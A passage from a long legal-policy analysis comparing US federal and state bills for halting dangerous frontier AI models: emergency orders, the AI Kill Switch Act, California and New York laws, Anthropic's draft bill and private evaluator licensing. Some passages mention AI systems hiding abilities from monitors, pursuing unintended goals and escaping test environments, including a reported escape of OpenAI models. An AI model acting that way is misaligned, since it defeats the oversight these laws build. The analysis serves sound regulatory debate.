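Breaking the bill's other rules leads to a lawsuit instead of an emergency order. A large developer must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. If Halden had promised in that plan to run the test it skipped, the Attorney General could ask a court for a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day and an injunction requiring Halden to comply. The bill does not waive the usual requirement to prove irreparable harm for this injunction, so the judge would have more discretion than in an emergency case.

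A state attorney general who had opted in to receive the federal reports could bring the same case. The state would have to notify the federal government beforehand if possible, and the U.S. Attorney General could join the case and appeal. A judge might order Halden to run the test before training further. A state could therefore slow a dangerous run even if the White House preferred to leave the company alone, but the state could not issue or enforce an emergency order.

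However, the Attorney General could take over from the state at any time. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described a similar power in the earlier discussion draft. Once a federal suit is under way, no state can sue over the same violations, and any earlier state case must pause. The state case resumes if the federal one ends without a binding decision on the merits. An administration friendly to Halden could try to keep the state case from resuming by suing the company, agreeing to a small payment and having the court enter the settlement as a final judgment. Requiring a judge to hear the state's objections before approving a settlement would make this harder.

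### The AI Kill Switch Act

On the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced another that would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require major AI companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users or shut down a system, and would let the Secretary order them to use it. The Secretary would act through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

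*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill's text is narrower in that the Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. But it also covers incidents that hurt no one, including any in which a system hid its abilities from a monitoring mechanism or pursued a goal that its developer and operator did not intend. AI systems pursue unintended goals fairly often, so much would depend on the requirement that the response be proportionate.

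| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| When the Secretary can act | An imminent catastrophic risk exists | A covered incident has occurred |
| Models in internal use only | Covered | Not covered under the initial definition |
| Deadline to object | 10 days | 48 hours |
| Who rules on the objection | The same Secretary, within 30 days | The same Secretary, within 5 days; silence counts as refusal |
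| When a court can review the order | After a final order | As soon as the Secretary issues it, if the company petitions within 60 days |
| How long an order lasts | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No fixed limit |
| Top fine for disobeying | $10 million a day, through a court | $20 million a day, imposed by the Secretary |

The Kill Switch Act has the same 48-hour and five-day deadlines as emergency appeals in aviation, but not the outside board that makes those deadlines valuable to a pilot. The Secretary could win by doing nothing for five days. However, a company could go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, weeks earlier than under the FRONTIER Act. The fines are more legally doubtful because the Secretary would impose them after a hearing within the department, which may not satisfy *Jarkesy*.

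Neither the order nor the fines would affect Halden's unfinished model, because the initial definition covers only systems that a company already offers to others and that earned the company and its affiliates at least $500 million in the previous year. If a covered incident occurred, however, the Secretary could subpoena witnesses and documents, which the Secretary of Commerce could not do under the FRONTIER Act.

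Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill is a hasty reaction to the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems. The bill's printed text is dated July 13, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the escape, so that criticism looks unfair. It is also unclear whether the bill would have applied, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and the models were experimental. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a better point in the same article when he warns that companies may aim only for the government's minimum standard and stop competing on safety.

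If Congress passed both bills unchanged, they could conflict. The Kill Switch Act does not mention section 8, so a company could argue that Homeland Security had no power to shut down a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The department would answer that it was responding to a past incident. Congress would do better to settle the matter in the text before an emergency arises.

### The Senate draft and the bill's prospects

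Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a third version. In September, Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the text, which was not public. According to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), the senators were considering letting the Commerce Secretary require developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. They were also debating a role for federal courts when the government wants to block a model's release.

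That role could take two forms. If the government needed a judge's approval to block a release, Halden could release its model while the case was pending, unless the judge quickly ordered it to wait. If officials could block the model first and Halden then had to sue, the draft would be closer to section 8, though perhaps with earlier access to court. Rozen reports that companies could challenge a decision in federal court, but that the senators had not settled how much power the government would have.

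The talks stalled before the November elections. Cruz said that the senators had no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In November, he told reporters he hoped the two parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

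The FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925, has not become law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November and that Lieu plans to keep pressing for the Kill Switch Act. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and would add disclosure and audit rules for AI that helps build new models. The reported changes do not alter section 8.

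Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3 will have to be reintroduced in the next. Democrats will then control both chambers, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry and has encouraged companies to police themselves. In September he suggested that existing powers were enough. If he vetoed the bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

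## State laws and Anthropic's draft bill: the government asks, a court decides

Under state laws on frontier AI, and under a federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026, an official who wants to punish or stop a developer has to sue, and a judge decides. The FRONTIER Act would instead let a cabinet secretary halt a model before a judge reviews the decision.

### California's two attempts

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training, a developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

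The bill kept rulemakers out of individual cases. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve regulations on which models the law covered and how auditors should work. The state Attorney General would receive incident reports within 72 hours and sue developers, and a court would decide. The board had seats for the AI industry and for open-source developers. If the board had also judged cases, Halden could have objected to being judged by a competitor, as the optometrists did in *Gibson v. Berryhill*. A competitor's vote on a general rule is less worrying because the rule binds the competitor too.

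The Attorney General could ask for an injunction, damages and a civil penalty. The main penalty applied only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. It could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. If Halden's computing cost $100 million, its first penalty could be up to $10 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them, so the veto settled little about who should bring or decide cases.

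A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which mainly requires developers to be open about their safety work. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident threatens someone's life. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

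SB 53 dropped the board, the compulsory audits, the duty to be able to shut a model down, and the clause that let the Attorney General ask for an injunction. If Halden had promised the skipped test in its published plan, the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. That would do little to deter a company in the middle of a $100 million run, and the run would finish long before a trial. The Attorney General might not hear about the skipped test, because Halden would have to report a critical safety incident, but skipping a test is not one. The state would depend on Halden's engineer to come forward, and the Act protects the engineer from retaliation if assessing such risks is part of the engineer's job.

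### New York and Illinois

New York similarly scaled back its RAISE Act before it took effect. The version legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, let the Attorney General seek an injunction, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it. The amended Act, which applies from January 1, 2027, removes the ban on release and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

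| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline for a report | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who sues | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Highest main penalty | 10% of training computation cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
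| Does the law itself provide for a halt? | Yes, by injunction | No | No |

New York also requires large developers to file a statement about their ownership with the new office, keep it up to date and help pay the office's costs. This resembles licensing, but the office cannot refuse a statement because it thinks a model is dangerous, so Halden would be registering rather than asking for permission. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which licenses banks and insurers and can take those licences away. If New York ever required a safety licence for AI, it could use the department's staff, who already know how to run a contested licensing case.

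Illinois followed in 2026 with S.B. 315. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, groups S.B. 315 with the California and New York measures because they all centre on safety plans that developers publish and carry out. Illinois also regulates the independence of outside auditors.

States still have some power to stop a model. California's Attorney General can seek injunctions against unlawful business practices, and New York's can seek them against repeated or persistent illegality. A judge might hesitate to halt a training run under laws written to address fraud, particularly when the legislature had considered an AI injunction and removed it. But according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, eight states suing OpenAI want a court to forbid further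 testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards. They also want a ban on creating models that could improve themselves until OpenAI can ensure that such models share human values. If a judge agreed, a state court could end up supervising a frontier laboratory without any licensing statute.

### Anthropic's June framework

The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test their models for four kinds of risk (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse) and pay for an outside evaluation.

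Anthropic offered legislators several options that they could combine to block a dangerous model. In each, a government agency looks for specific violations, such as a missing risk report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding by the developer or evaluator that a deployed model still poses a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

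The options differ in who makes the decision:

- The agency imposes the remedy itself, and the developer can challenge it through a fast court process.
- The agency has to sue, and a court imposes the remedy. Judges would hear urgent cases quickly.
- In an imminent catastrophe the agency acts at once, but the measure lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it.

Another option would let the agency act only on one of the listed violations, not on its own view of the danger. If the outside evaluator found that Halden's deployed model posed a significant catastrophic risk, that finding alone would justify a case. Without such a finding from either the evaluator or Halden, the agency could not sue over the danger.

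### The October draft

Anthropic later turned the framework into a draft bill and gave it to a few congressional offices. Politico obtained the draft and published it on October 16, and its terms are known from that leak and later reports. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the draft would let the Commerce Department ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

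Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds but lists more dangers. A model that helped someone make nerve gas could be grounds for an emergency order under that Act, whereas Anthropic's draft does not cover chemical weapons.

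Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes the bill's instructions that the court decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had written. The court would also have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public.

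Deciding the law without deference would change little, because federal courts have interpreted statutes for themselves since *Loper Bright* (2024). Judges normally defer somewhat to an agency's technical findings, though, so deciding the facts without deference would be a bigger change. Hashim reports that the draft never lets Commerce define what counts as a safe model, so judges would also have no official standard to apply. In Halden's case, the judge would have to decide how much help with a virus is too much, and the next judge could set a different limit.

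Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, made the harshest criticism of these terms. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Calvin as saying that Commerce would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would then weigh the harm of stopping the model but not the harm of letting it run. The order of the steps partly addresses the second complaint, because a judge would reach the weighing only after finding an imminent risk of mass death or enormous damage, and would be very unlikely to ignore that finding. But a developer's lawyer could argue that Congress had listed the harms to be weighed and left out the harm of letting the model run. Congress could prevent that argument by requiring the judge to weigh both harms, as courts ordinarily do before granting a preliminary injunction.

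Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the bar should not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He compared the draft to the way courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers, and said it would leave export controls and the government's other national security powers in place. That is hard to reconcile with the reported ban on action by any other agency or officer. They could both be true if a licence requirement for foreign users is not formally a suspension. The draft would then leave the same gap as the FRONTIER Act, and Commerce could repeat the June restrictions without a judge's approval by citing foreign military users.

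#### What would happen to the states

The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting at frontier companies, which would cover most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Hashim reports that the draft would go further than the FRONTIER Act by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The eight states' request against OpenAI would probably fail under such a clause.

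Calvin concludes that the draft would make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is today. That seems right for the states, but for the federal government it depends on the danger. Commerce's current tool is export control, which works through foreign users, and no existing statute clearly lets an official stop an American company from using a dangerous model on its own premises. The draft would add that power, which Mowshowitz calls a big improvement even though he opposes the draft.

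In June Anthropic wrote that Congress should override state law only in exchange for federal rules at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, argues that the draft fails that test because it is weaker than the framework and, in places, than existing state law. By October 20 the company had conceded part of the point, calling its wording on state law "not precise enough" and promising to rewrite it (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino said the new text would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down its models. He did not mention restoring a state court's power to order a shutdown.

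### The same warning under both procedures

Suppose Halden is large enough to need an outside evaluator. On Monday, March 1, with five weeks of training left, the evaluator finishes an assessment and concludes that the half-trained model could already help someone make a biological weapon and that an outsider could steal it. Both bills give the evaluator 72 hours to warn Commerce, so the warning arrives by Thursday, March 4.

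Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop the run that afternoon on "adequate evidence." The run would stay stopped while the Secretary considered Halden's objection, which could take up to 40 days.

Under Anthropic's draft, the run would continue while Commerce wrote its case. Anthropic's own lawsuit against the Pentagon is one example of how quickly a federal judge can act in a complicated AI dispute. The company sued on March 9, 2026 and won a preliminary injunction 17 days later. If Commerce took four days to prepare and the judge took 17, Halden would have to stop on March 25, after three more weeks of training and with 11 days left in the run.

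The judge could act much faster by issuing a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that freezes matters until a proper hearing. Under ordinary federal court rules, a judge can issue one without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable injury, and it lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. Commerce could then stop Halden by Friday, a day later than the Secretary could. But a judge who must decide every question afresh, and must be satisfied that no alternative exists, may not want to sign such an order based on one report. The two procedures would therefore differ more when the experts disagree than when the evidence is overwhelming.

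| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act emergency order |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | A federal judge in Washington | The Secretary of Commerce |
| What the government must show | An imminent risk above the thresholds, with no deference to its experts | Adequate evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk |
| The run in the meantime | Continues, unless the judge grants a temporary order | Stops |
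| When a judge examines the evidence | Before the halt | Usually after a final order |
| Who bears the cost of delay | People the model might hurt | Halden and its customers |

Suppose, for the last row, that each idle day costs Halden and its customers $10 million, or $210 million over the three weeks. If the feared disaster would do $1 billion in damage, stopping the run at once is worth the money only if the chance of disaster in those weeks is above 21%. If it would do $100 billion in damage, a chance of about 0.2% is enough. Both bills use one threshold for all catastrophes, but the larger the possible disaster, the weaker the evidence that should justify an immediate halt. A judge could take that into account if the statute allowed it. The draft's instruction to consider the developer's losses weighs against a halt.

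Under either bill, a mistaken halt would cost Halden money that it could not easily recover. A private company that asks for a preliminary injunction normally has to post security to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to be wrong, but the federal government does not have to.

The harm a delay can do also depends on the kind of danger. If the risk is that customers will misuse a finished model, three weeks of argument do little harm as long as Halden cannot release it in the meantime. Merger law works in a similar way. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then usually wait 30 days. Officials cannot forbid the merger themselves, but the wait gives them time to decide whether to ask a court to block it before it is completed. An AI bill could impose a similar wait whenever an evaluator reported an imminent danger. A wait before release would not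 help against thieves who wanted the unfinished model, or against a model that might escape during training. Those dangers exist while the computers are running, so a three-week delay could do much more harm.

### Why a judge should decide, and why not

The best reason to require a judge's approval is what happened to Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic corrected the Pentagon's factual mistake in court, but in June no court heard its side before the models went offline. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* adds that the private agreement ending the June restrictions gives the next developer no guidance. An unnamed White House official told Politico that officials had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us". If Commerce had needed a judge's approval for the controls, it would have had to describe the danger in writing,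 and Anthropic could have responded.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, makes a more general version of this argument. He considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but concedes that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit emergency shutdown powers, because a president who disliked a particular company could easily abuse them. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress very probably cannot protect an agency's decision-makers from presidential pressure, but the president cannot fire a federal judge over a ruling.

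An independent judge protects Halden from a wrongful halt but can't protect the public if Commerce never asks for a halt. Under the draft, only Commerce, which the president controls, could ask. The Justice Department might also be able to block a request, since its lawyers normally represent other departments in court. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, because only the Secretary can issue an emergency order, but the Act would not stop state courts from suspending a model.

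The draft does not appear to let anyone challenge the government's refusal to go to court, but Cimino's comparison with workplace safety suggests a remedy. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the Labor Secretary can ask a federal court to stop work that could kill or seriously injure someone before ordinary enforcement could remove the danger. The court can issue an order without notifying the employer, but that order lasts at most five days. If the Secretary arbitrarily refuses to go to court, the employees at risk can ask a judge to compel the Secretary to do so. Few people could show that a frontier model endangered them in particular, so an AI bill would have to name who could make that request, such as a state attorney general or the evaluator whose warning Commerce had ignored.

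Congress chose differently for mines. A federal inspector who finds an imminent danger in a mine orders everyone out immediately, and the operator argues about it afterwards before a separate commission. A factory hazard usually stays where it is, but gas in a mine can explode before anyone could prepare a court filing. Mowshowitz doesn't use the example of mines, but he wants a similar approach to frontier AI. Because some mistakes with AI cannot be undone, he wants officials to take a model down first and argue later, with a quick court challenge available to the company.

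Judges' lack of technical knowledge is a weaker objection than it first appears. A judge can appoint a neutral expert, and the test in Halden's case would produce results that experts from both sides could explain. The Secretary of Commerce is not an expert on viruses either and would rely on staff, although the staff do this work every day and a judge may see one such case in a career. Sending every petition to the Washington court would let a few judges gain experience, and Congress could designate a small panel of them to hear these cases.

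Secrecy raises a harder problem. Evidence that a model can help make a weapon may itself be instructions for making one, and some of it may come from spies. Federal judges handle such material regularly. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves wiretaps in secret, usually after hearing only the government. But a company cannot correct evidence it is not allowed to see, and the judge cannot fully explain a decision in public without describing the evidence behind it. A court adds less to what an honest official would do as more of the case is classified.

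Surveillance law also lets the Attorney General approve a wiretap in an emergency before a judge has seen the application, but the Attorney General must apply to the court within seven days or stop. Anthropic's June framework includes a similar option, under which an agency's measure lapses unless a court upholds it. With a seven-day limit, Commerce could stop Halden's run on March 4, and the run could resume on March 11 unless a judge had confirmed the halt. Halden would lose one week of its five if the halt were a mistake, and the halt would not have to wait for a hearing. Seven days might be too few for the judge to reach a final view, but enough to decide whether the danger looked real. Accounts of the October draft describe a suspension only with a judge's approval, so Anthropic appears to have left out the option that best answers its critics.

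### A bill drafted by a company it would regulate

Mowshowitz reads the draft as evidence that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than a lack of enforcement against everyone. The events of February and June gave the company an obvious reason for that fear, but it wanted narrow enforcement powers before its quarrel with the Trump administration. In July 2024, while California's legislature was considering SB 1047, Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator and limited the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Wiener's August amendments largely met both conditions. Anthropic has argued for narrow powers under both a friendly state government and a hostile federal one, so it probably holds the view sincerely, though it also stands to gain from it.

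The most direct evidence of that interest comes from the Senate. The news service Newsquawk, relaying sources who spoke to Punchbowl, reported that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Anthropic wanted developers to disclose their risks publicly, a requirement that would burden Anthropic too. It also objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to seek injunctions. If the report is accurate, Anthropic delayed rules under which a court might halt its own models.

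Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, attributes the opposite motive to Anthropic, arguing that it wants strict regulation because people close to the company would staff the evaluators and so control its competitors. The two suspicions are hard to reconcile, because a developer hoping to use the regulator against its rivals would want one that can stop them easily, and the October draft makes it hard to stop any developer. The charge is stronger against the evaluators than against the court, since the draft would let evaluators vouch for their own independence.

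Some of the draft's terms would be stricter on Anthropic than current law, including the power to halt internal use and a duty to report when a model escapes its test environment and reaches outside systems. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Bullock called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had done. The law firm Baker Botts stresses in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that the text is early and competes with several other proposals.

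Anthropic's position may have changed since its October draft. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for legislation that go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) says they include independent testing, with the government able to block models it considers unsafe, and risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* adds that Amodei now opposes broadly overriding state law.

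Hot Air's summary says the blocking power covers training as well as release, "subject to a defined administrative process". That phrase could mean that an agency decides and the developer can go to court afterwards, in which case Anthropic has moved most of the way to the FRONTIER Act's approach in six weeks. It could also mean that Commerce must complete certain steps before it sues, and a judge would still have to agree before Halden had to stop its computers.

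## Private evaluators: who licenses them and who can dismiss them

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft rely on private evaluators to notice that a model is dangerous and warn the government. Someone has to decide which firms are fit for this work and remove those that do it badly. The developer may also be able to replace its evaluator.

### Private regulators in return for legal protection

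*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that a government commission should license several private regulators, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose one or stay out. The private regulator would audit its members every year and certify those that met its standards. Nobody could then sue a certified developer over injuries or damage that a user caused by misusing its model. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers, or harm from a developer's own use of a model, such as an escape during testing.

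If Halden skipped a required test, its private regulator could withdraw its certificate. The commission could withdraw the regulator's licence for negligence, such as ignoring skipped tests it knew about. All the regulator's clients would then lose their legal protection, including those that had followed every rule. Ball intends this to stop developers from choosing the most lenient regulator.

Halden could not easily act on that threat, because it would not see its competitors' test results and could not tell whether the regulator was overlooking their mistakes. The commission might also hesitate to punish a bad regulator if doing so exposed several innocent companies to lawsuits. Ball admits the mechanism is blunt, but wants the commission to revoke licences only for serious misconduct, which means a merely careless regulator could keep its licence for years. The commission would find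 it easier to act if innocent clients kept their protection for a few months while they looked for another regulator.

A federal commission would also need a different appointment process. Ball wants Congress to appoint some of the members, but the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress cannot appoint members of a body that enforces the law. The President or a department head would have to appoint them, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* the President could very probably dismiss them.

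### What California kept of the idea

California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced a similar plan, SB 813, in 2025. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the state Attorney General would have designated private certifiers for three years at a time. Certification would have protected a model's developer from claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The Attorney General could have revoked a certifier's designation if, among other things, a model it had certified caused significant harm.

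The committee's analysis warned that certifiers competing for clients would have reason to lower their standards, and that the Attorney General had no clear way to monitor them. Applicants for the certifier role would have audited their own independence. The bill required the Attorney General to designate at least one certifier, and the bill's sponsor, Fathom, considered itself one of only a handful of organisations that could qualify. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when the private-governance paper came out. Fathom stood to gain an official role from a law it was promoting, though that does not make the idea wrong.

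CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators first reduced the legal protection to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, then removed it entirely. They also moved the power to designate evaluators from the Attorney General to a new commission, and finally to the existing Government Operations Agency. Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require developers to hire a designated evaluator and gives them little reason to do so. If somebody sues Halden over harm from its model, an audit that met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending an evaluator's designation, taking account of conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports, poor cybersecurity and other failings. Suspension gives the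 agency a milder option than Ball's commission would have.

A companion law, AB 1405, requires everyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register from 2029. The same agency can investigate auditors, remove them from the register and refer them to the Attorney General. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit. Without that clause, an auditor who finished a lenient report on Halden in March could apply to work there in April.

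According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI supported both laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to set up the system sooner. He also asked for advice on placing evaluators inside frontier laboratories, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. An evaluator working inside Halden might have noticed the skipped test within days, but might also have come to see its engineers as colleagues.

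### How an evaluator gets and loses a federal licence

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would require very large developers to hire evaluators licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce. To apply for a licence, an evaluator would have to submit a plan covering its test methods, staff qualifications, subcontractors, and how it will check that developers fix the problems it finds.

Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that its plan as a whole is adequate to ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" in the models it assesses. A model reaches that level if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator must therefore judge both how useful and how dangerous a model is, and two honest firms could easily disagree about the same model.

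The Under Secretary must revoke a licence after finding any of the following:

- The evaluator's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The evaluator has departed from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A change has compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it verified fall short of the acceptable level, unless it gave a proper warning.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
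- It has broken its duties under the Act, for example by knowingly misrepresenting something in a report.

Revocation is compulsory after such a finding, but the Under Secretary decides whether to make the finding. The bill gives the evaluator no separate judge and no appeal within the department. The evaluator would still normally get the notice and chance to comply that section 558(c) gives licence holders, and it could ask a court to review the decision under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard.

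Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks would advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licences. The Under Secretary would not have to follow their advice, and the bill sets no conflict-of-interest rules for the panels. Unless the department's regulations prevented it, a virologist employed by Halden's main competitor could advise on whether Halden's evaluator should lose its licence.

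Evaluators must report their funding sources and audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. These disclosures may reveal little, because if only about five companies need an evaluator, much of every evaluator's income will come from those five.

The bill also protects a licensed evaluator from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. The only exception is for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A hospital that lost its computer systems could recover nothing from the evaluator if no one died or was seriously injured. The protection depends on whether the evaluator had a licence when it assessed the model, so revoking the licence later does not remove it.

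Evaluators need some protection, because a catastrophe under the Act can cost more than $1 billion and few testing firms could pay a claim that large or insure against it. A cap on damages would provide that protection while still leaving careless evaluators liable up to the cap.

### A model fails after a warning

Suppose Halden is large enough to need an evaluator and hires a fictional firm, Marlow. On January 11 Marlow reports that Halden's released model will help a user design a dangerous virus if the user splits the request into small, innocent-looking questions. Marlow recommends a filter that reads whole conversations. Halden has 14 days to respond, and on January 25 it replies that it will install the filter only in its next model. Marlow then has seven days to give a signed opinion, and on February 1 it concludes that Halden's plan is inadequate. If Marlow had thought a catastrophe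 was imminent, it would also have had to warn the Secretary within 72 hours. In May somebody exploits the flaw.

The Under Secretary finds that the model fell short of the acceptable level. To keep its licence, Marlow must prove that it identified the flaw in a report and recommended an adequate remedy. It must also prove that the failure resulted from Halden's refusal to apply the remedy, and not from any defect in its own work. Marlow should succeed here, but small changes to the facts could cost it the licence:

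| What happened | Does Marlow keep its licence? |
|---|---|
| Marlow recommended a good filter, and Halden did not install it | Yes |
| Marlow recommended a weak filter, and Halden installed it | No |
| Marlow recommended a good filter, and Halden installed it badly | Probably, unless Marlow should have noticed |
| Marlow warned Halden by email but left the flaw out of its reports | No |
| Marlow used the best methods available and missed the flaw | No |

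The rule is harsh on an evaluator that worked carefully and missed a flaw nobody could have found, but surprisingly lenient on Halden. The bill requires Halden to describe its response to the report but does not expressly require it to install the filter. Unless the Under Secretary's regulations added that duty, Halden could answer every letter on time and ignore the advice without being fined.

Evaluators may write too many warnings, because a written warning protects their licence. If Marlow listed 300 possible flaws and an expensive remedy for each, almost any later failure would be on the list. Halden could not fix everything and would struggle to tell which flaws mattered. Requiring evaluators to rank flaws by severity would help.

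Evaluators could be too lenient because the developers they evaluate pay them and can replace them. Suppose Halden pays Marlow $30 million a year, and reporting a doubtful flaw would raise the chance that Halden hires another firm next year by 40 percentage points. Reporting the flaw would then cost Marlow $12 million on average. If losing its licence would cost Marlow $100 million, leaving the flaw out is profitable unless doing so raises the chance of revocation by more than 12 percentage points. For a flaw that will probably never cause a disaster, the increase could easily be smaller. An honest firm would report the flaw anyway, but it might lose clients to firms that did not.

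### The same official licenses evaluators and uses their reports

The Under Secretary would rely heavily on the evaluators' findings. Evaluators send their reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The Under Secretary also settles disputes over what a developer may black out in the public version of a report, and advises the Secretary on emergency orders.

This arrangement gives the Under Secretary a good view of each evaluator's work, but it also puts pressure on the evaluator. If the White House wanted Halden's model on the market, Marlow would know that the official receiving its critical report could end its business. The Under Secretary may also be slow to revoke a licence, because doing so could mean admitting that the office had approved a bad plan.

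As an outside check, the bill provides for a yearly report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The office would count the licensed evaluators, assess whether they can meet demand, and examine how independent they are of the AI industry. The President cannot dismiss its head, but the office can only recommend changes. The bill also does not require it to examine whether evaluators are independent of the Under Secretary.

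### Paying for an audit but not for its result

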